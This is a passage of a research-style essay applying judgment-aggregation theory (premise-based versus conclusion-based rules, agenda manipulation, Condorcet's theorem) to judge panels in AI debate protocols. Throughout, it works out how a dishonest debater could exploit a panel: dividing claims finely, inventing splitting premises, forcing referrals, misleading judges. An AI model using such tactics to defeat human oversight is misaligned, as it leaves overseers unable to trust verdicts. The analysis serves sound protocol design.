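*The Complexity of Probabilistic Lobbying* (Binkele-Raible, Erdélyi and colleagues, 2009) also drops the assumption that a bribed voter is certain to vote as the lobby wants. In its model, each voter has some probability of voting yes on each issue, and the lobby pays to raise that probability in steps, at prices set separately for each voter and issue. The lobby wants every issue to pass, just as the proponent of a conjunctive claim wants every subclaim to pass under the premise-based rule.

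If the lobby can pay voters separately for each issue, it can easily find its best plan by working out what it would cost to bring each voter above the required probability on that issue, then paying for the cheapest majority. The problem becomes NP-complete if the lobby can only pay a voter a lump sum that is spread equally over all the issues. A debater who argues about one subclaim at a time is closer to the easy case.

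Binkele-Raible and colleagues also considered a rule under which an issue passes if the voters' average probability of voting yes is above one-half. In their example with two voters and three issues, paying the first voter $75 is enough to pass all three, even though only one voter is above one-half on each issue. A panel that averages its judges' confidence has the same weakness, since a debater can make up for one doubtful judge by making another very confident. Averaging still leaves the two rules in the same order for a conjunctive claim, as long as every judge is at least as confident of each subclaim as of the top claim.

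Suppose all three judges initially accept the subclaims about lives and fairness, and the opponent has one argument against each subclaim. Each argument has a 30% chance of convincing each judge, independently of the rest. Under the premise-based rule, the opponent wins if at least two judges reject the same subclaim, which happens about 39% of the time. Under the conclusion-based rule, the opponent wins if at least two judges each reject at least one subclaim, even if they reject different ones, which happens about 51% of the time.

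The opponent's chance of winning would be about 22% under either rule if it had only one of the two arguments, or if both arguments always misled the same judges. The conclusion-based rule favors the opponent here because a second argument can mislead judges whom the first did not, so the opponent's advantage depends on how correlated the judges' errors on the two arguments are.

How hard it is to change votes in a real debate also depends on how many arguments a debater has to make, because the whole panel hears each one. One strong argument that the policy is unfair might change four votes at once. Giving four judges four different doubts takes four arguments, and a cap on length, like the one Kenton and colleagues needed, may not leave room for them. A vote count can therefore exaggerate how hard it is to defeat a claim under the premise-based rule, where the changed votes must all be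 on one subclaim. The opponent is still no worse off under the conclusion-based rule, since the same argument wins under that rule too.

None of the bribery models described here includes a second debater trying to win the votes back, but adding one doesn't change the ordering of the rules. For any pair of debater strategies, the proponent of a conjunctive claim is at least as likely to win under the premise-based rule as under the conclusion-based rule, so the best chance of winning it can guarantee itself against a capable opponent is also at least as high.

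This reasoning assumes that the same arguments produce the same opinions under both rules and that judges report those opinions honestly. It can also fail if the two rules come with different procedures. For example, holding a separate debate for each judge uses the conclusion-based rule but lets the proponent tailor its case to each judge, which might help the proponent more than the change of rule hurts it.

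### Using disagreement as a warning

A cautious designer might accept a claim only if both rules accept it. For a conjunctive claim, this is the same as using the conclusion-based rule, because the premise-based rule accepts whenever the conclusion-based rule does. Accepting a conjunctive claim if either rule does is the same as using the premise-based rule. For a disjunctive claim, requiring both rules to accept gives the premise-based rule, and requiring only one gives the conclusion-based rule. Requiring both is stricter than using either rule alone only for mixed claims.

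With a purely conjunctive or disjunctive claim, then, running both rules can reveal that they disagree, but it adds no new verdict. This check takes little extra work if the panel is already voting on every subclaim, since each judge's verdict follows from her own rulings. A disagreement means that the majorities for the subclaims are made up of different judges and that the choice of rule will decide the debate. It does not show which rule is right, or whether the judges reached their views honestly or a debater steered them there.

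Agreement between the rules gives little reassurance. On the panel of nine where every subclaim passed 8 to 1, the rules agreed, but the opponent needed to change only one vote to make them conflict. A designer could record how many vote changes would reverse each verdict, as well as whether the verdicts agree. For that panel, the number would be four under the premise-based rule and one under the conclusion-based rule.

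Warnings may be more useful over many debates than in a single one. A debater can learn to exploit either rule by producing the same kind of profile, in which each subclaim keeps its majority but few judges accept them all. If conflicts become much more common during training while the questions and judges stay the same, the debaters may be learning to exploit the voting rule, or they may be getting better at raising real objections. Someone would have to read the arguments to find out.

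### Sending conflicts to a second panel

The designer could send the case to a new panel instead of letting one rule settle the conflict. This helps if the first panel happened to be unrepresentative, but much less if the conflict reflects how people in general see the question.

Suppose a third of all potential judges hold each of the three views in the triage table, and the designer picks judges at random. A second panel of three would have about a 22% chance of producing another conflict. The chance rises to about 57% for a panel of nine and more than 99% for a panel of 101, because larger panels reflect the population more accurately, and in this population two-thirds accept each subclaim but only one-third accept the policy.

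The second panel also needs a rule, and which debater gains from a referral depends on the rule that the referral replaces. In the same population, with a single panel of three under the conclusion-based rule, the proponent wins 26% of the time. Sending conflicts to a second panel that uses the same rule raises this to 32%, because the proponent gets another chance in cases it would have lost. Under the premise-based rule, the referral instead lowers the proponent's chance of winning from 48% to 37%.

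If judges are added to the first panel, whoever chooses them may be able to change the verdict. In an example from the survey by Baumeister and colleagues, three judges are trying a colleague for taking a bribe, and their votes have the same pattern as the triage table. Under the premise-based rule they would convict. The chief judge wants an acquittal, so she adds two judges from a list of three candidates, choosing the only pair that would reverse the verdict. Under the conclusion-based rule, the verdict would have been an acquittal with any of the three pairs. Random selection would prevent this kind of manipulation, provided that neither debater could challenge the judges selected.

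Referral also takes time, and the delay often benefits one side. If the hospital keeps its old triage rules until the debate ends, the opponent gains from delay. On the panel of nine, the opponent could force a referral by changing one vote but would need to change four to make both rules reject the policy. If the policy is already in force, the proponent gains from delay. On the panel where two judges accepted only lives and three accepted only fairness, the proponent could force a referral by changing one vote but would need to change three to make both rules accept the policy.

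Lawyers already use such tactics. In international arbitration, parties can challenge an arbitrator they consider biased, and Baumeister and colleagues note that some do so to remove an arbitrator who is likely to rule against them, or to postpone a defeat they expect. A debater in training has no old policy to protect, but it still gains from a second chance when it is about to lose. The designer can remove much of the benefit of delay by limiting each debate to one referral and letting a verdict from the first panel take effect in the meantime. But that panel's two verdicts conflict, so the designer still has to choose one.

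## Can a debater win by choosing how the claim is divided?

A debater can win this way under the premise-based rule. The verdict depends on which subclaims the panel votes on, and in a recursive debate the proponent proposes them. Li and colleagues accept a division only if correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct answer to the claim, so every valid division leads a single consistent judge to the same verdict. But a panel's majority rulings can contradict each other, so two valid divisions of the same claim can lead to opposite verdicts.

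Brown-Cohen and colleagues require only that an honest proponent can find one stable division of the claim, because training will steer the proponent away from divisions that lose. With a panel, the same training would probably steer a dishonest proponent toward divisions that exploit the way the judges disagree.

### Dividing more finely

Suppose everyone agrees that the triage policy is fair if and only if it is fair to each of five groups of patients. Five judges all think it is unfair, but each has a different group in mind:

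| | Older patients | Disabled patients | Children | Patients who live far away | Patients who speak little English | Fair overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | reject | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Judge 2 | accept | reject | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Judge 3 | accept | accept | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| Judge 4 | accept | accept | accept | reject | accept | reject |
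| Judge 5 | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Majority | accept, 4 to 1 | accept, 4 to 1 | accept, 4 to 1 | accept, 4 to 1 | accept, 4 to 1 | reject, 5 to 0 |

No judge believes the policy is fair, so the panel unanimously rejects the claim that it is fair when voting on that claim directly. But if the panel votes on each of the five groups and applies the connection rule, it finds the policy fair.

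Splitting a conjunctive claim further never hurts the proponent, as long as the judges' opinions stay the same, because a majority for a subclaim is also a majority for each of its parts. Splitting can turn a loss into a win by spreading the objections over more votes, and further splitting widens the margins. If every judge has one objection and the objections are spread evenly over k subclaims, each subclaim wins 1 − 1/k of the votes, which is 80% for five subclaims and 90% for ten. A fixed supermajority requirement is therefore weak protection against a proponent who can keep dividing the claim.

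The method works only if the judges object for different reasons. If all five thought the policy was unfair to older patients, the subclaim that it is fair to them would fail 5 to 0, no matter how many other subclaims the proponent added.

Dividing a disjunctive claim more finely helps the opponent, because it splits the claim's supporters among more alternatives. A proponent who controls the division will therefore leave such a claim whole. In Pettit's time-clock example, the proponent would ask the workers whether the clock would do at least one of the two things, and would win 2 to 1. So a proponent who knows the judges' views and can leave a claim undivided never does worse under the premise-based rule than under the conclusion-based rule, whatever form the claim takes.

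An opponent with the same control would merge subclaims. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) studies merging with a hypothetical agenda setter who has no vote and prefers the unpopular side of every issue. The agenda setter bundles issues so that popular proposals fail. Merging the five groups into one vote on fairness would have that effect here.

Distance-based rules are open to the same kind of control. De Haan modeled an outsider who adds or deletes issues to get particular rulings from the rule that minimizes total Hamming distance. In the earlier example, the panel of five accepts lives, fairness and affordability by 4 to 1 each but rejects the policy 3 to 2. The closest consistent outcome is to adopt the policy. If "fair and affordable" were a single subclaim, it would pass by only 3 to 2, and adopting the policy would tie with rejecting it.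 The proponent can break the tie in the policy's favor by splitting that subclaim in two.

### A premise that splits the doubters

A proponent can use a similar method on a claim that has no natural parts. Any claim C follows from some other claim Q together with the link "Q if and only if C". Let C be that the hospital should adopt the triage policy, and let Q be that most patients would accept it:

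| | Q: most patients would accept the policy | Link: Q if and only if C | C: adopt the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Judge 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| Judge 3 | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept, 2 to 1 | accept, 2 to 1 | reject, 2 to 1 |

Judges 2 and 3 both think that the hospital should not adopt the policy. Judge 2 thinks that patients would accept it, so she rejects the link. Judge 3 thinks that they would not, so she accepts the link. Q and the link both pass, and C follows from them although two of the three judges reject it.

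C is true exactly when Q and the link are either both true or both false. This connection rule is logically valid for any pair of claims C and Q.

On a panel of any odd size, the proponent needs only one judge who accepts C. Suppose eight of nine judges reject C. The proponent looks for a Q that the one supporter and four of the doubters accept. The supporter and the other four doubters then accept the link, so both premises pass 5 to 4 and the panel accepts C. If no judge accepts C, the method fails, because each judge accepts either Q or the link but not both, so only one premise can get a majority.

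The proponent has to know the judges well enough to find a suitable Q, and the judges have to read "if and only if" as logicians do. Judge 3 accepts the link only because she rejects both halves of it. In ordinary speech, however, the link suggests that patients' opinions ought to settle the matter. Dietrich and List point out that if connection rules have this kind of stronger meaning, a judge can consistently reject the premises, the conclusion and the rule connecting them. Judge 3 could then reject the link too, and it would fail.

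Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives a more natural version. The chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but two of its three members disagree. The chair replaces that question on the agenda with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth implies inflation. One member accepts both propositions, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Both pass 2 to 1, and together they commit the board to the view that prices will rise.

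### The same question in other words

A debater can change the verdict just by dividing the same question differently. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, take an example from the German parliament's 1991 debate over whether to move itself and the government from Bonn to Berlin. They imagine a committee of three and assume that each institution must be in one of the two cities. Member 1 wants to move both, member 2 only the parliament, and member 3 only the government.

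If the committee votes separately on moving the parliament and moving the government, both motions pass 2 to 1. But the parliament also considered a motion that the two institutions should stay together. If the committee votes on moving the parliament and on keeping the two together, the first motion passes and the second fails, because only member 1 wants them in the same city. The parliament then moves without the government. A third pair of motions gives yet another result:

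| The committee votes on | Result | Member who wanted this |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the parliament; moving the government | Both move | Member 1 |
| Moving the parliament; keeping the two together | Only the parliament moves | Member 2 |
| Moving the government; keeping the two together | Only the government moves | Member 3 |

All three pairs describe the choice equally well, since the answers to any one pair determine the whole choice. Whoever chooses the pair decides which member gets their preferred outcome. If the top claim is that both institutions should move, the conclusion-based rule rejects it 2 to 1 whichever pair is used.

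Cariani and colleagues call a rule translation invariant if its result does not depend on which propositions the group treats as basic. They proved that, for panels that must give complete and consistent rulings, the translation-invariant rules are exactly those they call sectarian. A sectarian rule sorts the judges into groups that agree about everything and adopts the whole view of one group. Which group it picks depends only on how the judges are grouped, not on what they believe. The theorem applies if there are at least log₂(n + 2) basic propositions, where n is the number of judges, so three are enough for a panel of five and four for a panel of nine.

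One sectarian rule adopts the view held by the most judges and breaks ties in favor of the judge who comes first on a list. On the triage panel no two judges agree about everything, so the first judge on the list would decide the case. No sectarian rule treats the judges equally in every case, and unless one judge always decides, some judge can gain by misreporting. Cariani and colleagues conclude that a panel must accept a dictatorship, insincere voting or dependence on the frame. A panel that may leave questions open can be both translation invariant and fair to its judges, for instance by returning the most common complete view, or all the tied views if there is a tie. On the triage panel all three views tie, so this rule would settle nothing.

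### What immunity would require

Dietrich asked more generally which rules would be immune to a person who controls the agenda, the list of propositions that a group votes on. He set three standards:

| Standard | What a change of agenda cannot reverse | What the rules must satisfy | When only a dictatorship remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A ruling on a proposition that is on both agendas | Independence and coherence | On closely connected agendas, such as rankings of three or more options |
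| Full | Also a ruling that merely follows from the panel's other rulings | Independence for everything the agenda settles, and strong coherence | On every agenda with more than one issue, unless the result ignores the judges |
| Focal | A ruling, stated or implied, that every judge supports | Implicit consensus preservation | Never by itself, but on almost every agenda if combined with the basic standard |

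Coherence requires that when the agenda gets longer, the rule for the longer agenda can keep the earlier rulings for at least some views that the judges might hold on the new propositions. Strong coherence extends this to any new agenda that settles everything the old one did, even in different words. Implicit consensus preservation requires the panel's rulings to imply anything that every judge's view implies. Dietrich proved that this is the same as requiring the panel always to adopt one judge's complete view, though not always the same judge's. The results in the last column for the basic standard, and for its combination with the focal one, also assume that the panel adopts any complete view that all its judges share.

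The premise-based rule fails even the focal standard, since changing the agenda reverses a unanimous ruling in the example of the five groups. The unanimity rule that Nehring and Puppe identified does better. It meets the basic standard if the panel can vote only on the policy and its two conditions, because the ruling on each proposition depends only on the votes for that proposition. But it fails the focal standard, because every judge on the original triage panel thinks that the policy meets at least one condition, yet under this rule the panel finds that it meets neither.

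### When earlier rulings bind later ones

A debater may also be able to divide a claim across several debates. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) studies groups that vote on propositions in sequence and let their earlier rulings settle later ones.

In List's example, adapted from Pettit, three ministers agree that the government can increase spending on any two of education, health and defense without raising taxes, but not on all three. Each minister wants to increase a different pair, and all three oppose a tax increase. If they vote on taxes first, then education, health and defense in that order, they reject the tax increase, approve more money for education and health, and have to reject more for defense even though a majority wants it. If they vote on spending first, all three increases pass 2 to 1 and the government must raise taxes despite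 the ministers' unanimous opposition. A minister who cares mainly about defense would want the vote on taxes to come last.

List proved that taking propositions in two different orders can lead to opposite rulings exactly when the group's initial majority views contradict each other. List and Pettit's theorem implies that no rule meeting their conditions can always avoid this. If the order makes no difference for a particular set of views, and extra support never hurts a proposition, a judge who prefers rulings closer to her own views gains nothing by misreporting them.

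This result matters for any debate system that stores its rulings as precedents. A proponent could hold five separate debates on whether the triage policy is fair to a particular group, such as older patients or disabled patients, and win each by 4 to 1. Those rulings would already imply the answer in a sixth debate on whether the policy is fair. This would work even if every debate used the conclusion-based rule, because each subclaim in the sixth debate was the top claim in an earlier one.

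### Why a vote on the whole claim is harder to exploit

In a single debate with a fixed top claim, the proponent gains nothing by rearranging the votes under the conclusion-based rule. A judge who thinks the policy is unfair to children votes against its fairness however the debaters divide the claim. A judge who doubts that the hospital should adopt the policy still votes no after the proponent brings in patients' opinions.

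But this protection requires that the judges reason consistently and that the division not change their opinions. List describes someone who is initially inclined to accept two arguments about compulsory national service. One is that it is unjustifiable because young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and the other is that it is justifiable because it reduces crime. He rejects national service if he considers freedom first and accepts it if he considers crime first. Gold and List (2004) used this model in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain why a person's decision can depend on how a problem is presented. A debater who chooses the subclaims also has some control over what a judge considers first, and could change the judge's sincere verdict that way.

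A debater can also exploit a judge's uncertainty by dividing a claim into many subclaims. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of each of five independent subclaims. She might accept all five, although the chance that they are all true is only about 33%. If a computer works out her verdict on the top claim from these answers, it will record that she accepts a claim she ought to consider probably false. Asking her about the top claim directly would avoid this, but only if she can judge it as a whole. Debate is meant for claims too large to judge that way, so the conclusion-based rule is least secure for the claims that most need debate.

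### Defenses for panels that vote on subclaims

Letting the opponent propose a rival division can leave the panel with two valid divisions that give opposite verdicts. In the original triage case, the opponent could ask the panel to vote on whether the policy saves more lives, and on whether it saves more lives if and only if it is fair. Judges 2 and 3 each accept one condition and reject the other, so the second proposition fails and the hospital turns the policy down. Cariani and colleagues doubt that a group can always settle such a dispute by debating it, because two divisions may be equally good by every criterion and it is unclear what the debate would be about. If the judges vote on which division to use, and know which verdict each would produce, those who care about the outcome will pick the division that gives their own verdict, so the result is the same as under the conclusion-based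 rule.

The designer could instead require a claim to survive both divisions. But the opponent can also look for a premise Q that splits the judges, and pair it with "Q if and only if not C". If a claim has to survive any division the opponent can devise, one doubting judge can therefore be enough to defeat it. Even if eight of nine judges accept the policy, a well-chosen Q would defeat it.

A second defense is to have the panel vote on the connection rule. This can catch a proponent who has left out a condition that most judges consider necessary. It doesn't help with the example of the five groups, where everyone accepts the rule, or with the method that uses Q, where the rule is a logical truth. It can even lead the hospital to adopt a policy that no judge supports. Suppose one judge rejects the claim about lives, another rejects the claim about fairness, and a third accepts both but rejects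 the connection rule because she thinks cost matters too. Both subclaims and the rule then pass 2 to 1. This could not happen on an odd-numbered panel with two necessary subclaims and a fixed connection rule. Requiring every judge to approve the rule would prevent it, but one judge could then block any division. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the parties agree at the start on a procedure that rejects divisions people cannot easily verify, and a proponent who offers such a division loses. This keeps out invalid divisions but would allow the division into five groups, which is valid and easy to verify.

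The designer could also make the proponent commit to a division before it knows who the judges are. That makes it harder to find a suitable Q, which has to split the doubters on a particular panel. Dividing the claim more finely requires much less information about the judges. Suppose every potential judge thinks the policy is unfair to exactly one of the five groups, with a fifth of them choosing each group. A randomly selected panel of five would still accept all five subclaims about 71% of the time, and a panel of nine about 90% of the time. Debaters could learn during training how judges typically disagree, even if they never knew in advance who would be on a panel.

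Early commitment also removes much of recursive debate's efficiency, because debaters normally divide only the subclaims that someone disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe having to write out the full argument as a significant sacrifice. Fixing only the first level of the division would sacrifice less efficiency, but would leave the proponent free to choose how to split claims further down. If a neutral person writes the division, that person gains the power to decide close cases.

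Limiting the number of subclaims is simple, but the limit has to cover the whole debate. Li and colleagues' sensitivity test limits each step separately, and a claim that needs q true subclaims has a sensitivity of q. If the highest permitted sensitivity is 3, a proponent who divides fairness into five groups at once loses. The proponent can pass the test with the same five groups by first dividing the patients into two categories, then splitting one into two groups and the other into three. The pair of Q and the link also passes, because its sensitivity is only 2.

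Even with a limit of two subclaims, a claim that only one judge accepts can pass. The designer could instead require more agreement on each subclaim as the number of subclaims grows. Under the limit on dissent that follows from stability, the panel would accept each of k necessary subclaims only when fewer than 1 judge in 2k rejects it. Dividing the claim then gives the proponent no advantage over a majority vote on the whole claim. But with five subclaims, a panel of nine would have to be unanimous on every one, and the opponent could win by persuading one judge that the policy is unfair to one group.

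## Which rule reaches better verdicts, on facts and on values?

When a conjunctive claim is either true or false as a matter of fact, the premise-based rule is better at accepting true claims and the conclusion-based rule is better at rejecting false ones. Which rule is right more often overall depends on how accurate the judges are, how many there are, and what share of the claims they hear are true. On questions of value, there may be no correct answer to check a verdict against, and the choice then depends on whether a panel owes people consistent reasons or only a decision.

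### Three judges who are usually right

Most comparisons of the two rules start from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose every voter has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

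Assume for now that both triage questions, lives (A) and fairness (B), have correct answers. Assume also that each of three judges is right on each subclaim with probability 0.7, and that all errors are independent. A majority is then right on a given subclaim with probability 0.784 (0.343 that all three are right, plus 0.441 that exactly two are).

If both subclaims are true, the premise-based rule accepts the policy when a majority is right on each subclaim, which has probability 0.784 × 0.784, or 0.615. Under the conclusion-based rule, a judge accepts the policy only if she is right on both subclaims, which has probability 0.49. The panel accepts it if at least two of the three judges do, which has probability 0.485.

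If exactly one subclaim is true, the hospital should not adopt the policy. A judge accepts it only if she is right about the true subclaim and wrong about the false one, which has probability 0.21. The panel then wrongly accepts the policy with probability 0.169 under the premise-based rule and 0.114 under the conclusion-based rule. Larger panels, with judges of the same quality, give these probabilities of acceptance:

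| Judges | Both true: premise-based | Both true: conclusion-based | One true: premise-based | One true: conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.485 | 0.169 | 0.114 |
| 9 | 0.812 | 0.475 | 0.089 | 0.024 |
| 101 | over 0.999 | 0.420 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

Under the conclusion-based rule, adding judges makes the panel worse at recognizing a true claim. A single judge accepts a true two-part claim with probability 0.49, and a majority vote magnifies her slight tendency to reject it, which is Condorcet's theorem in reverse. The effect reverses once competence exceeds √0.5, or about 0.707, because a judge who is right that often on each subclaim is right on both exactly half the time.

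*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2001) extends this result to any number of necessary subclaims. The competence needed is about 0.79 for three subclaims and 0.84 for four. For a claim split into three at each of five levels, which gives 243 leaves, it would be 0.997. The premise-based rule needs judges who are only better than even on each subclaim, but the panel must be large enough to get every subclaim right.

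These results depend on both kinds of independence. If the judges who are right about lives are always the ones who are right about fairness, both rules accept a true claim with probability 0.784. If all the judges make the same mistakes, a panel of any size performs like one judge. Judges who hear the same debate probably share some mistakes, so the table overstates how well a large panel would perform.

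### Right verdicts and right reasons

Which rule is right more often also depends on how often the subclaims are true. If each is true half the time, independently of the other, the policy deserves adoption in a quarter of cases. Three judges with a competence of 0.7 then reach the right verdict 80.7% of the time under the premise-based rule and 80.9% under the conclusion-based rule. If the subclaims are still independent but are true together in half of all cases, the premise-based rule is right 73.3% of the time and the conclusion-based rule 69.3%.

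Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) compared the two rules in general in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* and summarized the results in a shorter paper, *Democracy and Argument*. They assumed an odd number of judges, equal competence on both subclaims, and independence throughout. The premise-based rule is usually more accurate, but the conclusion-based rule does better when the panel is small, the judges are not very competent, and few claims are true.

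The conclusion-based rule has this advantage because judges can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Suppose the policy is fair but does not save more lives. A judge who gets both points wrong still correctly rejects it. Such mistakes can help only when the claim is false, so they matter more when most claims are false.

If only verdicts reached for the right reasons count, the premise-based rule is always at least as good. The conclusion-based rule succeeds in this sense only if a single majority of judges is right on both subclaims, and that majority would also make the premise-based rule succeed. With three judges, the probability of success is again 0.615 for the premise-based rule and 0.485 for the conclusion-based rule, whichever subclaims are true. Pettit had already drawn on tentative calculations with Rabinowicz to argue that this comparison is the one that matters, since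 deliberation is supposed to produce understanding. Bovens and Rabinowicz note the possible reply that if knowledge only requires a reliable method, the conclusion-based rule may sometimes produce more of it.

Which rule is better for a debate panel depends on how people use its rulings afterward. If the panel is right to reject the hospital's policy but does so for a wrong reason, the rejection still protects patients as well as any other would. But if people reuse the mistaken ruling that the policy is unfair, the mistake spreads to other decisions.

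List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006) objects to using a single accuracy figure. A medical test that always comes back negative is useless, yet it is almost always right if the disease is rare. In the example where a quarter of the policies deserve adoption, a panel that rejected every policy unheard would be right 75% of the time, so 80.9% is less impressive than it looks. Such a panel would also be useless for training, because an honest proponent would get no more reward than a dishonest one.

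List prefers to report how often a rule accepts true claims and how often it rejects false ones, and to choose a rule according to which error is worse. Suppose tenure requires excellence in both teaching and research. A university worried about its reputation would want the conclusion-based rule, while a junior academic would want the premise-based rule. A hospital that thinks a harmful policy is much worse than a missed opportunity has the same reason as the university to vote on the conclusion.

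### What a successful debater does to these figures

Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges do better than chance, but a skilled debater can make them do worse than chance. Suppose both subclaims are true, but the opponent argues so well against the fairness subclaim that each judge has only a 0.4 probability of being right about it. With three judges, the probability that the panel accepts the policy falls from 0.615 to 0.276 under the premise-based rule, and from 0.485 to 0.191 under the conclusion-based rule.

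A dishonest proponent can do the same damage in the other direction. Suppose the policy saves more lives but is unfair, and each judge detects the unfairness with probability only 0.4. The table gives the probability that the panel accepts the policy in each case:

| Judges | True claim, misleading opponent: premise-based | True claim, misleading opponent: conclusion-based | False claim, misleading proponent: premise-based | False claim, misleading proponent: conclusion-based |
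|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.191 | 0.508 | 0.381 |
| 9 | 0.240 | 0.076 | 0.661 | 0.310 |
| 101 | about 0.02 | under 0.001 | about 0.98 | about 0.05 |

Under the premise-based rule, if each judge is more likely to be wrong than right on one decisive subclaim, a majority of the panel is even more likely to be wrong, and adding judges makes the error more likely still. A larger panel therefore helps a debater who can mislead most judges.

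The conclusion-based rule looks much safer against a dishonest proponent. Each judge accepts the false claim with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, so a large panel usually rejects it. But a panel of 101 also rejects 58% of true claims when nobody is misleading it, so much of this safety comes from rejecting most claims, true or false. If the proponent can get each judge to accept the false subclaim with probability above about 0.714, each judge is more likely than not to accept the whole claim, and larger panels then help the proponent under this rule too.

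### How often the rules conflict, and what a conflict means

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how often the rules conflict, which List calculated for judges who form their views independently. If the four consistent views of the triage case (accept both subclaims, only A, only B, or neither) are equally likely, the rules conflict 9.4% of the time on a panel of three and 21.6% on a panel of eleven, approaching 25% as panels grow.

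If every way of distributing probability over the four views is instead equally plausible, the frequency approaches a lower figure, 12.5%. List compared these numbers with those for the best-known voting paradox, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. With three options, the corresponding frequencies of that paradox are about 8.8% and 6.25%.

These frequencies are sensitive to small changes in the assumed probabilities. If the probability of accepting both subclaims rises from 25% to 26% and the probability of accepting neither falls to 24%, the chance of a conflict reaches 54% with 1,001 judges and keeps rising toward certainty as more judges are added. Other equally small changes make it fall toward zero. The calculations therefore show that conflicts could be common, but a designer would have to measure how judges' views are distributed to know whether they are.

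List cites work by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker on a 1990 referendum in California. Less than 6% of the voters they sampled supported the combination of results that won on three environmental propositions. This shows how few people may agree with every majority decision, although the referendum was not a discursive dilemma, because no further conclusion depended on the propositions.

Conflicts between the two rules are also more common when the claim is true, at least if nobody is misleading the judges. On a panel of nine judges with a competence of 0.7, the rules conflict 34% of the time when both subclaims are true, 7% when only one is, and 1% when neither is. If each subclaim is true half the time, the claim is true in 71% of conflicts. On a panel of three, it is true in only 49% of them, which is why the two rules were almost equally accurate there.

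This would be a good reason to follow the premises when a larger panel's rulings conflict, but a debater can invalidate it. When the dishonest proponent in the last table argues before nine judges, the rules conflict over the false claim 35% of the time, about as often as they do over a true claim that nobody has distorted. A conflict is then almost no evidence of whether the claim is true. Treating conflicts as evidence for a claim also gives proponents a reason to produce them.

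### Judges who sense a fault but cannot find it

All these calculations assume that judges are better at ruling on the parts than on the whole. List describes cases where the reverse is true. In one, the board of a space agency has to decide whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. If a component is faulty, each expert may well notice that something is wrong without being able to say which component it is.

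Suppose the shuttle has three components and the board has nine experts. When one component is faulty, each expert has a 70% chance of judging the shuttle unsafe. She blames the faulty component with probability 0.4 and each of the other two with probability 0.15. If the board votes directly on safety, it finds the shuttle unsafe 90% of the time. If it votes on each component, as the premise-based rule requires, it does so only 28% of the time, because a majority rarely blames the same component. Under this rule, the chance of finding the shuttle unsafe falls toward zero as the board grows.

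List advises panels to vote on whichever propositions the judges can rule on better than chance. These may be intermediate steps in the reasoning rather than the final conclusion or the smallest premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that a panel can vote on such steps too.

The shuttle case resembles the obfuscated arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues worry about, where a debater can tell that an argument contains a flaw but cannot locate it. If human judges can often sense flaws in the same way, the conclusion-based rule has an advantage on false claims. But on claims too large to judge as a whole, a judge's vague sense that something is wrong may be no more accurate than chance. A designer could test this by asking judges about claims with known answers, before and after showing them the subclaims.

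### Judges who share a goal

Even a judge who only wants the panel to be right can sometimes help more by voting insincerely. Her vote makes a difference only when the others are closely divided, and their division is itself evidence she should consider. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) compares the two rules for judges who take this into account.

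In their model, the judges all want the correct verdict, and they agree on the connection rule and on how to weigh the two kinds of error. Each judge gets her own imperfect impression of the subclaims. Given the truth, these impressions are independent of each other, and the judges do not confer. The model leaves out judges with opposed aims, who vote insincerely for a different purpose.

De Clippel and Eliaz proved that if such a panel can achieve a result in equilibrium by voting on the top claim, it can also achieve that result in equilibrium by voting on the subclaims. In an equilibrium, no judge can improve the expected result by changing only her own strategy. To reproduce a vote on a conjunctive claim, judges who would have voted yes accept every subclaim, and the rest reject every subclaim. Since every other judge accepts or rejects all the subclaims, a judge who submits a mixed ballot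 can only make the claim pass or fail, which she could already do by voting yes or no on the claim itself.

The premise-based rule can also do strictly better. In their example, three judges consider a claim that needs two of its three subclaims. When the first and third are true, each judge has a one-half chance of seeing that both are, and a one-quarter chance of seeing only the first or only the third. In every other situation the judges see the truth. A judge who sees only one true subclaim can't tell whether she has missed another. If the panel votes on the subclaims, one judge's vote for the first and another's vote for the third can both count toward the claim. Sincere voting on the subclaims gives the wrong verdict 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best shared strategy for voting on the top claim.

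In large groups the difference almost always becomes negligible, because judges can correct for the conclusion-based rule's bias. The judges with a competence of 0.7 accept a true claim with probability 0.49 and a claim with one false subclaim with probability 0.21. If a judge who is inclined to reject a claim still votes yes one time in five, the probability of a yes vote rises to 0.592 for the true claim, which is above one-half, and to 0.368 for the false one, which is below it. A panel of 101 then accepts the true claim about 97% of the time instead of 42%, and the false one about 0.3% of the time.

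De Clippel and Eliaz's result concerns the best equilibrium, and to find it judges would have to know how reliable their impressions are. Few people on a panel would vote against their own view one time in five. A designer could get a similar effect by lowering the conclusion-based rule's threshold, for instance by accepting the policy if at least 36 of 101 sincere judges do. But the dishonest proponent described earlier would then win about 92% of the time instead of 5%. It's difficult to set a threshold that makes the rule both good at recognizing true claims and hard for a proponent to exploit.

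### Does a panel owe people consistent reasons?

Whether the triage policy saves more lives is a question of fact, but whether it treats patients fairly may not be. If no fact settles the question of fairness, a judge can't have a competence of 0.7, or any other number, on it. Pettit's main argument for voting on premises is based on freedom rather than accuracy. He holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them, and that a body with power over others must therefore let them contest its decisions. They can do that only if the body gives reasons for its decisions and is accountable for those reasons.

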